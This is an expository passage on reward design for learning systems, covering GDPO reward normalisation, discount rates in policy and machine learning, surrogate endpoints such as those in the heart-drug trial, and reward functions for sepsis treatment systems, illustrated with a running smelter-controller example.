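*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, also identifies a loss of information. Suppose the model writes two answers and each can pass or fail two tests. If the first answer passes no test and the second passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both tests, the advantages are the same. GDPO calculates the advantages for each test separately and then adds them, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the results across the whole training batch.

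Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When they trained the smallest model to use software tools, it averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On several mathematics tests, the two methods' accuracy was within a percentage point, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. Other developers have already adopted GDPO, for example in *APE* (2026), on image generation, and in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

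In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems and for the much easier task of keeping its answers under a length limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

They then gave the reward for length only when the answer was also correct, which is a mild form of priority. The table shows the results with GDPO on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

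| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and length | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, the model solved slightly fewer AIME problems than before but did better on the four other mathematics tests. At the smelter, a similar rule would count savings only on days when dust stays below a limit.

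Developers can also build a rough priority into a weighted sum by keeping the less important component small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search systems with an answer score between 0 and 1 and adds at most 0.25 for finding useful documents. A perfect answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one, but the bonus can still change the order of answers in between. For example, an answer worth 0.5 with the full bonus beats one worth 0.7 without it. Its developers compared several weights on thousands of saved runs to see how often the bonus reversed the original ranking, which takes little compute and no new training.

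Rescaling each component separately makes sense when the units are arbitrary, but it discards any prices the designer has set. Suppose the smelter's designer has expressed the savings, deaths and lake damage in dollars, and GDPO compares one bypass day with one scrubber day. It turns the $20,000 saving into an advantage of 0.71 for the bypass, the deaths into −0.71 and the $2,000 of lake damage into −0.71. These add up to −0.71, so training favours the scrubber whether the designer prices a death at $1 or at $100 million. If the components already have prices, the designer should add them up before rescaling.

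## Deciding how much later effects count

The smelter's late deaths have so far counted in full, although they lie 15 years ahead. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an effect 15 years away keeps 1/1.02¹⁵ of its weight, or about 74%. The table applies several rates to the late deaths from one bypass day, at $13 million per death. The immediate risk ($13) and the damage to the lake ($2,000) still count in full, and the saving is $20,000:

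| Yearly rate | Weight of a late death | Late deaths | Total harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $26,000 | $28,013 | Run the scrubber |
| 2% | 74% | $19,318 | $21,331 | Run the scrubber |
| 3% | 64% | $16,688 | $18,701 | Bypass it |
| 7% | 36% | $9,424 | $11,437 | Bypass it |

The better choice changes at about 2.5%.

### Three reasons to discount

A single discount factor can express a judgment about the future, reflect a return on money or keep learning stable. These purposes are largely unrelated, and a value that suits one is usually wrong for the others.

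People have to judge how much it matters when an effect happens, and no measurement can show whose judgment is right. One resident may think that a death in 15 years is exactly as bad as a death today, while another cares more about the people who live in the town now.

At 3% interest after inflation, $20,000 grows to about $31,200 in 15 years, so $20,000 invested today would cover a bill of $31,200 due then. This is a good reason to discount the future cost of replacing the scrubber. Investment returns justify discounting deaths only if somebody invests the savings from the bypass and later spends the proceeds on saving lives, and the smelter's owners have no plan to do this. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also says that discounting effects other than money needs a justification besides investment returns. It adds that people's preference for having good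 things sooner does little to justify discounting what happens to people who aren't born yet.

The third reason, keeping learning stable, has nothing to do with how bad a late death is.

A designer can also reasonably discount the savings from future bypass days, because the plant could close and those savings would then never come. But the pollution from past bypass days still kills people after the plant has closed, so the chance of closure is no reason to discount those deaths.

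### The Ramsey formula

Economists often build a discount rate from separate parts, using a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate, and δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which later wellbeing counts for less merely because it is later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η = 1 and a quarter as much if η = 2.

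The best-known dispute over these values concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern used a very low δ in his 2006 review for the UK government, and William Nordhaus objected in 2007 with a higher one:

| | δ | η | g | r | Total harm of a bypass day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $23,119 | Run the scrubber |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $13,659 | Bypass it |

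Stern kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. He argued that a person's date of birth is otherwise no reason to count them for less. Ramsey had already called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Nordhaus chose values that match the returns people earn on investments. If factories and schools return 5.5% a year, a climate project that returns 1.4% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Stern's defenders can answer that market returns reflect the choices of people alive today, and that nobody has promised to give the proceeds of those other investments to the people climate change harms.

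Over long periods, even a moderate discount rate greatly reduces the weight of later effects. The Mercatus Center calculates that $1 million received in 100 years is worth $369,711 today at a rate of 1%, $52,033 at 3% and $1,152 at 7%. If the dollar value assigned to a death stays fixed, a 3% rate makes one death today count as much as about 19 deaths a century from now.

Experts disagree less about the discount rate than about its parts. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the average was 1.1%, because some experts gave much higher figures. The median recommendation for the discount rate was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. Most didn't derive their recommendation from the simple Ramsey formula. The same team later surveyed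 philosophers and reported that they and the economists agree on climate policy paths, but for different reasons.

Some economists object to using the formula to judge regulations. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Broughel (2017) argues that the formula conflicts with basic principles of cost-benefit analysis. *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate* bases the rate on time preference instead of the return on capital, and recommends 3.5% for American projects whose effects stay within one generation. It also calls choosing a rate "intrinsically a normative exercise", which means it requires a judgment about what is right. At 3.5%, the controller would bypass the scrubber.

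### When the price of a life grows

The growth term, ηg, assumes that people in the future will be richer, so losing a dollar will matter less to them. Dying won't matter less to them, though, and richer people pay more to avoid a given risk. The US Department of Transportation already raises its value of a statistical life as real incomes rise. A designer who fixes the price of a death at today's level and discounts it for growth accounts for the falling value of a dollar but not for the larger amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

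Suppose the price of a death grows by 1.5% a year. A death in 15 years is then priced at $13 million × 1.015¹⁵, or about $16.3 million. At a 3% discount rate, a day's late deaths count as $20,864 instead of $16,688, and the total harm is $22,877. The scrubber now runs, though it didn't at the same discount rate with a fixed price. The growth in price offsets about half of the discount rate, so deaths are effectively discounted at about 1.5% a year.

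If η is 1 and the price of a life rises at the same rate as consumption, the growth term almost cancels out, leaving little more than pure time preference. With Stern's figures, deaths would then lose 0.1% of their weight a year. With Nordhaus's higher η, they would still lose about 3.5% a year, and the controller would still choose the bypass.

### The official American rates

Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to use discount rates of both 7% and 3%, according to the National Law Review. The 7% rate represents the return on private investment, while 3% is the rate at which ordinary savers discount future consumption. CEA (2017), a brief from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, explains that OMB based the 3% rate on the return on long-term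 government debt, which averaged about 3% after inflation in the 30 years before 2003.

Interest rates then fell. OMB (2023) repeated the calculation for 1993 to 2022 and found an average return of 1.7% on ten-year government debt. It added 0.3 percentage points to convert to a different measure of inflation, giving 2.0%, and the revised circular dropped the 7% rate. At 2.0%, an effect 15 years away keeps 74.3% of its weight, which is enough to keep the scrubber running in the first table.

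The new rate lasted less than a year. It applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 circular (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). OMB did both on February 12. As of the end of June 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda included no later memorandum about Circular A-4.

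OMB also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). It still updates one appendix of that circular with current interest rates. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) gives rates after inflation of 1.6% for ten-year government debt and 2.0% for 20-year debt. Averaging the two for the smelter's 15 years gives 1.8%, and at that rate the scrubber would run. But the memo limits these rates to uses such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building, and excludes regulatory analysis.

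Federal agencies now discount a pollution rule's later effects at 3% and 7% a year, while the government expects to pay about 2% on its own long-term debt. If the price assigned to a death stays fixed, the smelter's controller chooses the bypass at both regulatory rates. If that price grows by 1.5% a year, the controller keeps the scrubber running at 3% but still chooses the bypass at 7%. The price would have to grow by about 4.4% a year for the controller to keep the scrubber running at 7%.

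Going back to the older rates doesn't show that 2% was a mistake, because nobody recalculated the return on government debt. EDGI, a group that campaigns for access to environmental data, argues in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts in economics and philosophy widely back 2%. A designer who copies an official rate should at least record which version it comes from, because the controller may outlast the policy.

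### Carbon prices and the discount rate

Changing the discount rate affects the social cost of carbon more than the smelter's total, because most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide occurs much more than 15 years ahead. A dollar of damage in 100 years counts as 5 cents at 3% and 14 cents at 2%. Resources for the Future's *Circular A-4* notes that lowering the rate from 3% to 2% can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon.

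A lower discount rate doesn't always favour the scrubber, since its electricity may come from burning fuel. Suppose again that running it causes 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a day. The table uses the three prices that EPA published in 2023 and compares the cost of a scrubber day, including carbon, with the harm of a bypass day:

| Yearly rate | Carbon price per tonne | Cost of running the scrubber | Harm of bypassing it |
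|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $21,200 | $19,965 |
| 2% | $190 | $21,900 | $21,331 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $23,400 | $22,809 |

Bypassing the scrubber is now slightly better at all three discount rates. A lower rate gives more weight to both the late deaths in the town and the climate damage from the electricity. A designer who lowers the rate for the deaths but copies a carbon price calculated at a higher rate would unknowingly give the climate damage too little weight.

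US agencies now rarely need to make this calculation. They had used a social cost of greenhouse gases since 2008, according to *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) then told them that "few to none" of their decisions would require a money value for these emissions. The memo lists the choice of a discount rate among the uncertainties that it says make such values misleading. Where the law does require a value, it says the discount rate should follow the 2003 circular. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the guidance revoked the Biden administration's figure of $190 a ton, the middle price in the table.

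### One rate for everything or several

The UK Treasury's 2022 *Green Book* discounts most effects at 3.5% a year over the first 30 years, but effects on health and life at 1.5%. The difference of 2 percentage points is the growth term of the Ramsey formula, which the Treasury leaves out for health. The smelter's total harm is $17,532 if all effects are discounted at 3.5%, and $22,809 if deaths are discounted at 1.5%, so the scrubber keeps running only under the separate rate.

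A similar argument applies to the environment. As people get richer, they can produce more cars and telephones, but they can't produce more clean lakes at the same pace, so a lake may become more valuable compared with everything else. Suppose the $2,000 of damage from a bypass day is the permanent loss of fish worth $60 a year. At a rate of 3%, that loss is worth $60 / 0.03 = $2,000 today. If the value of the fish grows by 1% a year, the loss is $60 / (0.03 − 0.01) = $3,000, the same as if the designer had kept the value at $60 a year and used a rate of 2% for the lake.

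The classic argument for a single discount rate comes from a 1983 paper by Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin. Suppose a safety programme prevents one death and costs $10 million whenever it starts, and a designer discounts money at 3% a year and deaths at 1%. The cost per discounted death prevented is $10 million if the programme starts today, $8.2 million if it starts in 10 years and $3.8 million if it starts in 50. Waiting longer always looks like better value, so the programme never starts.

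This argument is strong when starting now rules out starting later. It is weaker at the smelter, because the town can run the scrubber both now and later, and running it in 2076 can't prevent today's pollution. Judging options by cost per death prevented also makes waiting look better than it is, because the ratio keeps improving even when the benefit has become small.

Separate discount rates do cause a problem for a reward function with a single discount factor. Suppose a resident prices a death at $13 million, so she would choose $15 million today over preventing one death today. If both are delayed by 15 years, with money discounted at 3% and deaths at 1.5%, the money is worth $9.6 million and the prevented death $10.4 million, so the delay alone reverses her preference. This violates the temporal indifference condition of Bowling and colleagues, which requires the same delay to shrink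 every difference in value by the same factor.

The designer can repair this by discounting everything at 3%, adding the calendar date to the state and raising the price of a death by about 1.5% a year. A death in 15 years is then priced at $16.2 million before discounting, which gives it the same weight today as under the separate rates. The price has to keep rising with the calendar date. If someone resets it to $13 million every year, the controller will always plan to protect later lives at the higher price, then use the lower one when the time comes.

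### Rates that fall with time

Many economists recommend lower rates for the distant future. One reason is uncertainty about the rate itself. Suppose that the right rate is either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal probability. The average to use is the average of the two discount factors, since these are what multiply the harm:

| Delay | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
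|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 3.0% |
| 15 years | 0.861 | 0.481 | 0.671 | 2.7% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |

After a century, the 5% case has almost no weight left, so the 1% case determines nearly the whole average.

OMB used this reasoning in 2023. It simulated 100,000 possible paths of future interest rates, none of them below zero, and averaged the discount factors. The resulting rate stayed at 2.0% until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172. The decline would have made no difference for the smelter, because the deaths from its pollution today come around 2041.

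Falling rates can make a plan inconsistent if they depend on the distance from the present. Suppose the designer uses 3% for the first 15 years of any delay and 1% for every year after that. Consider a single bypass day 15 years from now, whose late deaths come 30 years from now. Today, the years between the saving and the deaths are discounted at only 1%, so the harm is $24,408 when valued on the day of the saving, and the controller plans to run the scrubber that day. But when the day arrives, the deaths are only 15 years away, so the rate is 3% and the harm falls to $18,701. The controller then bypasses the scrubber. If it repeats the calculation every day, it will always plan to run the scrubber in 15 years but never run it.

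Unlike rates that depend on how far away an effect is, rates tied to calendar years don't change a plan merely because time passes. Under OMB's schedule, the rate for the year 2100 was 1.8% whether an analyst looked at it from 2023 or from 2090. OMB intended to update the schedule every three years, and an update could change a plan, but changing a plan after learning more about interest rates isn't a mistake.

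### What common machine-learning settings do

Knox reports that the discount factors in the learning algorithms of papers he has seen never exceed 0.999 and are usually 0.99 or less. If the smelter's designer lets such a setting define the task as well, with one step per day, a death 15 years away lies 5,475 steps ahead:

| Factor per day | Equivalent yearly rate | Weight of a death in 15 years | Late deaths from a bypass day |
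|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 3,800% | About 10⁻²⁴ | Practically $0 |
| 0.999 | 44% | 0.4% | About $110 |
| 0.9999 | 3.7% | 58% | About $15,000 |
| 0.999946 | 2% | 74% | About $19,300 |

An annual discount rate of 3% corresponds to a daily discount factor of 0.999919. The controller's choice therefore depends on the factor's fifth decimal place, although engineers often set it to two decimal places.

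Knox recommends checking how long it takes for discounting to reduce a reward to 10% of its value. The number of steps is log(0.1) / log(γ), which is about 229 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. At the smelter that is 229 days if the controller acts once a day, but less than 10 days if it acts every hour with the same factor. Moving the factor ten times closer to 1, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the time about ten times as long.

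A small example from Knox shows that the discount factor γ can change which policy is best, as well as how easily a system finds it. A system repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. One gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The 2 arrives one step later, so it is worth 2γ. The best policy takes the loop with the smaller reward when γ is below 0.5, and the other loop when γ is above 0.5.

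Knox advises against discounting later rewards when defining a task that has a natural end, such as a car journey. The sum of rewards is finite without discounting, people don't judge outcomes by shrinking them at a constant rate per step, and an undiscounted total is easier to interpret. Engineers can still use a discount factor below 1 inside the learning algorithm.

Removing the discount doesn't help if each training run at the smelter covers only one year, because the late deaths fall outside it. Knox points out that when a run stops while the task continues, the algorithm should add an estimate of the value of what comes afterwards. But the algorithm learns that estimate from the rewards in its training runs. The deaths come 15 years after the pollution, so a one-year run that starts with clean air contains none of them, and the estimate will leave them out too.

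Without discounting, a controller that runs forever needs another way to keep its total finite. One option is to maximise the average reward per day over the long run. After 15 years of constant bypass, each day brings $20,000 in savings and 0.002 deaths from old pollution, so the average counts late deaths in full. It also ignores the first 15 years, when the town gets the savings without the deaths. For the smelter, averaging amounts to a discount rate of 0%, so a designer who chooses it is still making a judgment about the future. Bowling and colleagues prove that the form of the objective, whether a discounted sum, a plain total or an average, follows from the preferences it must represent. They also cite Silviu Pitis, who argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference people might consider rational.

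The designer can keep the judgment about the future apart from the learning algorithm by charging the late deaths on the day of the bypass. At $13 million per death and 2% a year, the reward for a bypass day is then

20,000 − 13 − 19,318 − 2,000 = −1,331

and the controller runs the scrubber. A factor of 0.99 in the learning algorithm no longer matters for this choice, because it reduces the saving and the harm from the same day equally. If the simulator is long enough to include the deaths themselves, the designer has to take them out of the reward on the day they occur, or they will count twice. The charge also has to rest on an estimate, made years before anyone dies, that a bypass day causes 0.002 deaths.

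## Finding stand-ins for effects that arrive late or cannot be seen

Nobody could obtain that estimate by waiting and counting deaths. Suppose the smoke spreads over a city where 5,000 people die in an average year. A smelter that always bypasses its scrubber eventually adds 0.73 deaths a year, while chance alone moves the yearly total up or down by about √5,000, or 71. Over n years, the smelter adds 0.73n deaths and the random variation grows to √(5,000n). Statisticians usually want an effect to be at least twice as large as the random variation, which they call two standard errors:

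0.73n = 2 × √(5,000n), so n = 4 × 5,000 / 0.73² ≈ 37,500 years

This assumes that the city knows exactly how many people would die without the smelter. If it has to learn that from an equally long period of clean air, it needs about 75,000 years with the smelter and another 75,000 without it. In a town of 10,000 with about 100 deaths a year, detecting the same 0.73 deaths would still take 750 years.

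### A model of dose and response

The penalty for late deaths therefore has to come from a dose-response model, which estimates how much harm a given exposure causes. With invented figures, the model for this city might be

5,000 × 0.0073 × 0.02 = 0.73 deaths a year

Here 5,000 is the usual number of deaths, 0.0073 is the proportional increase for each extra microgram of fine dust per cubic metre of air, and 0.02 is the number of micrograms that constant bypass adds. Dividing their product by 365 gives the 0.002 deaths per bypass day.

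Researchers can measure the effect of a microgram only where exposures differ by much more than this. If the air in two such cities differed by 10 micrograms, the dirtier one would have 365 more deaths a year. The random variation in that difference is about 100 deaths, so one year of records would show it. But the dirtier city may also have more smokers or more old people, who would account for some of the 365. The designer then has to apply the result to a difference 500 times smaller. At that scale, the true effect may be close to zero if people's bodies cope well with small doses, or larger than the model predicts if the first few micrograms do the most damage.

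Any error in the model becomes an error in the reward. At $13 million per death and a 2% discount rate, the harm from a bypass day exceeds the saving by only $1,331. If a microgram of dust is 7% less deadly than the model assumes, bypassing would be better. More training won't reveal such an error, because the simulator uses the same model to calculate deaths.

### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that arrives later, as when cancer researchers measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once we know the history of the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

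P(outcome | surrogate, action) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The condition holds if the action affects the outcome only through the surrogate and no unmeasured cause affects both. It isn't enough for the surrogate to predict the outcome. Suppose the smelter's scrubber removes both dust and a toxic gas. Dust and gas have always risen and fallen together, so past dust readings predict the deaths from both. If the owners install a filter that stops 90% of the dust but none of the gas, the predicted deaths fall by 90%, but deaths from the gas continue.

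Heart patients died because of a similar mistake. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats looked like a way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with three drugs. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they compared.

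After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 taking the placebo, or about 48 additional deaths for every 1,000 people treated. A second trial, of the remaining drug, ended early in 1992 because more of the treated patients died, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

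The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected survival in ways that counting beats didn't capture and the investigators couldn't explain. A controller rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have prescribed these drugs and recorded a success. However, the trial doesn't show that the drugs harm every heart patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence. A finding that a surrogate works or fails applies to particular treatments and patients.

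A surrogate can also mislead when it improves on average but not among the people who most affect the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of an online service that gets loyal subscribers to use it much more, while those likely to cancel use it slightly less. Average use rises, but so do cancellations. Researchers call this the surrogate paradox.

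At the smelter, a controller might time its bypass days so that smoke exposure falls by 1 microgram for 9,000 healthy residents and rises by 2 for 1,000 frail ones. Average exposure then falls by 0.7 micrograms. But if each microgram causes one yearly death per 100,000 healthy people and one per 1,000 frail people, deaths rise by about 1.9 a year. The designer can prevent this by giving more weight to the exposure of frail residents.

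### Combining several early measurements

Several surrogates together may capture effects that any single one misses. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them using two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the early measurements but ended before the late outcome. The other contains people's early measurements and late outcomes, but not their treatment.

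The method first uses the second data set to predict the late outcome from the early measurements and facts about people before treatment. It then calculates this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages for treated and untreated people. For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in older records, each extra mathematics point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

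The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | The experiment assigns treatment at random, or at random among people with the same recorded characteristics |
| Surrogacy | The early measurements together meet Prentice's condition |
| Comparability | The same early measurements and characteristics predict the same late outcomes in both data sets |

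Athey and colleagues prove that these two incomplete data sets can't be used to check whether the assumptions hold. In their advertising example, clicks look like a good surrogate for sales if people who clicked on informative advertisements often bought the product. But a misleading advertisement can attract many clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a surrogate reduces the error in predicting sales.

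They tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the programme had randomly assigned 4,405 people to take part and 1,040 to a comparison group, and researchers had followed both for nine years. Participation raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues hid the later Riverside data and built the index from records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares its estimates with a simple method that assumes the early effect on employment will last:

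| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Early effect assumed to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, but the simple method gave almost twice the true effect because the programme helped most at the beginning. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls the simple method an "autosurrogate" and notes that companies sometimes multiply the early effect by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect. In Riverside, a factor of 0.55 would have worked at six quarters, but nobody could have known this without the later results.

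Because Athey and colleagues had the hidden data, they could test the assumptions. With six quarters of early data, they found no clear violation of surrogacy, but comparability failed. Average employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records and characteristics, a gap of three standard errors. The index still came close to the true effect. If surrogacy is not assumed, the data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they can't show whether the programme helped.

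This was a fairly easy test because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average that the index had to predict, and people who have a job early on often keep it. The smelter's late deaths have no comparable early measure. The designer could combine dust, gas and lung tests in an index, but would still need records from elsewhere that link these measurements to deaths.

Evidence from business is encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of Netflix tests, concluded that running more and shorter tests is probably worth the loss of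 reliability. A city can't reverse 15 years of exposure the way Netflix can usually reverse a change that turns out badly.

### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning to look for better treatment policies. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known system, the AI Clinician.

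The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days later and negative if not, with returns between −100 and 100. Komorowski and colleagues could reward survival directly because the records already included the deaths. But this reward came only at the end, after up to 18 decisions.

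Other designs add a reward at every step, often based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, with higher scores being worse. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the values below. Those for SOFA and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of severely ill patients, come from an earlier design.

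| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Patient survives | +15 |
| Patient dies | −15 |
| SOFA score stays the same and is above zero | −0.025 |
| SOFA score changes by x points | −0.125 × x |
| Lactate changes by x units | −2 × tanh(x) |
| Treatment violates sepsis guidelines | −10 |

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points in one step. The total is then multiplied by 0.1 and limited to between −2 and 2.

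As with money and deaths, these weights imply exchange rates. A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52 points, as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score, which is half its full range. Before the final limit applies, the difference between survival and death is 30 points. Violating a guideline is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. This threshold makes sense if the violations are mostly errors, but it prevents the system from finding treatments much better than those the guidelines recommend.

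The lactate term also gives some patients a higher return for getting worse and then recovering than for staying stable. If lactate jumps by 4 units in one step, the patient loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four steps, the patient gains 6.1 points. Lactate is back where it started, but the return is 4.1 points higher than if it had never moved, which is as much as a 14 percentage point higher chance of survival would add. The designers capped the lactate term at each step so that step-by-step rewards wouldn't outweigh survival, but they didn't cap the total across steps.

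One problem with the SOFA score is that it changes in steps. *TECM* (2025) points out that platelet counts of 102 and 149 get the same score, while a count of 99 gets a worse one, although 102 is much closer to 99. It replaces the steps with a smooth curve. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another problem, which a smooth curve doesn't solve. The score for the heart and circulation depends on the vasopressor dose, so giving the drug worsens the score by definition. A patient on a small dose of the vasopressor noradrenaline gets 3 points, while a patient with low blood pressure and no drug gets only 1. Training a controller to minimise the score therefore penalises the use of vasopressors, even when they would save the patient.

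*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a separate penalty for vasopressors to a smooth SOFA score. If the score already includes the dose, this penalises the drug twice. In a test on other hospitals' records, the AI Clinician, which was rewarded only for survival, recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Rewarding survival and rewarding a surrogate can therefore push treatment in opposite directions.

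### Judging a treatment from old records

Rewarding survival doesn't guarantee that the AI Clinician's advice is good, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can see that 100 of them are gravely ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% for these patients and from 10% to 5% for the others. If doctors give it to 80 of the gravely ill and 20 of the others, 41 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated. The drug helps both groups, but in the records it seems to roughly double the risk of death. A larger data set with the same gaps doesn't fix this problem, which is called hidden confounding.

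*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises another criticism, that such systems may recommend dangerous treatments to the sickest patients. Suppose each of these patients has a 40% chance of surviving, whatever the dose. Doctors have given the usual dose to thousands of them and each of the 24 other doses to only four. The chance that at least three of the four patients on a rare dose survive is 18%, so this will almost certainly happen for at least one of the 24. A system that picks the dose with the highest average survival will then recommend a rare dose whose patients survived by luck.

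Komorowski and colleagues couldn't safely try their policy, the AI Clinician, on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from records of decisions made under another. They gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had acted much as the AI Clinician would have. On the records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, the AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. But if doctors had an independent 50% chance of choosing the recommended dose at each of 18 steps, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive the recommended treatment throughout. A few unusual patients can then determine the result. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that estimation gets harder the more the two policies differ.

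The system's developers replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that little can be inferred where the two policies differ. They acknowledged that their estimate might be biased, but saw no sign that it favoured the least sick patients. They had said from the start that the system needed clinical trials.

A simulator can show how large the error may be, since researchers can run a policy in it and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients in which the learning system couldn't see their blood sugar or whether they had diabetes. Two methods of off-policy evaluation rated the learned policy too highly, and it performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator. Later treatment systems also rely on off-policy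 evaluation, so reliable benchmarks for them "remain elusive", according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

Recent work has made it easier to compare rewards but hasn't removed this problem. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains the same algorithm with four rewards, one based on survival, one on SOFA and lactate, one on a general score for vital signs, and one on preferences learned from clinical notes. Any difference between the resulting policies then comes from the reward. But the algorithm still learns only from records, so a hidden cause can bias what it learns under all four. The 2026 benchmark that reported the vasopressor problem builds its simulated patients from the same hospital database the AI Clinician used, and a simulator built from records can reproduce the confounding in those records.

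### Rewarding outcomes or the means to them

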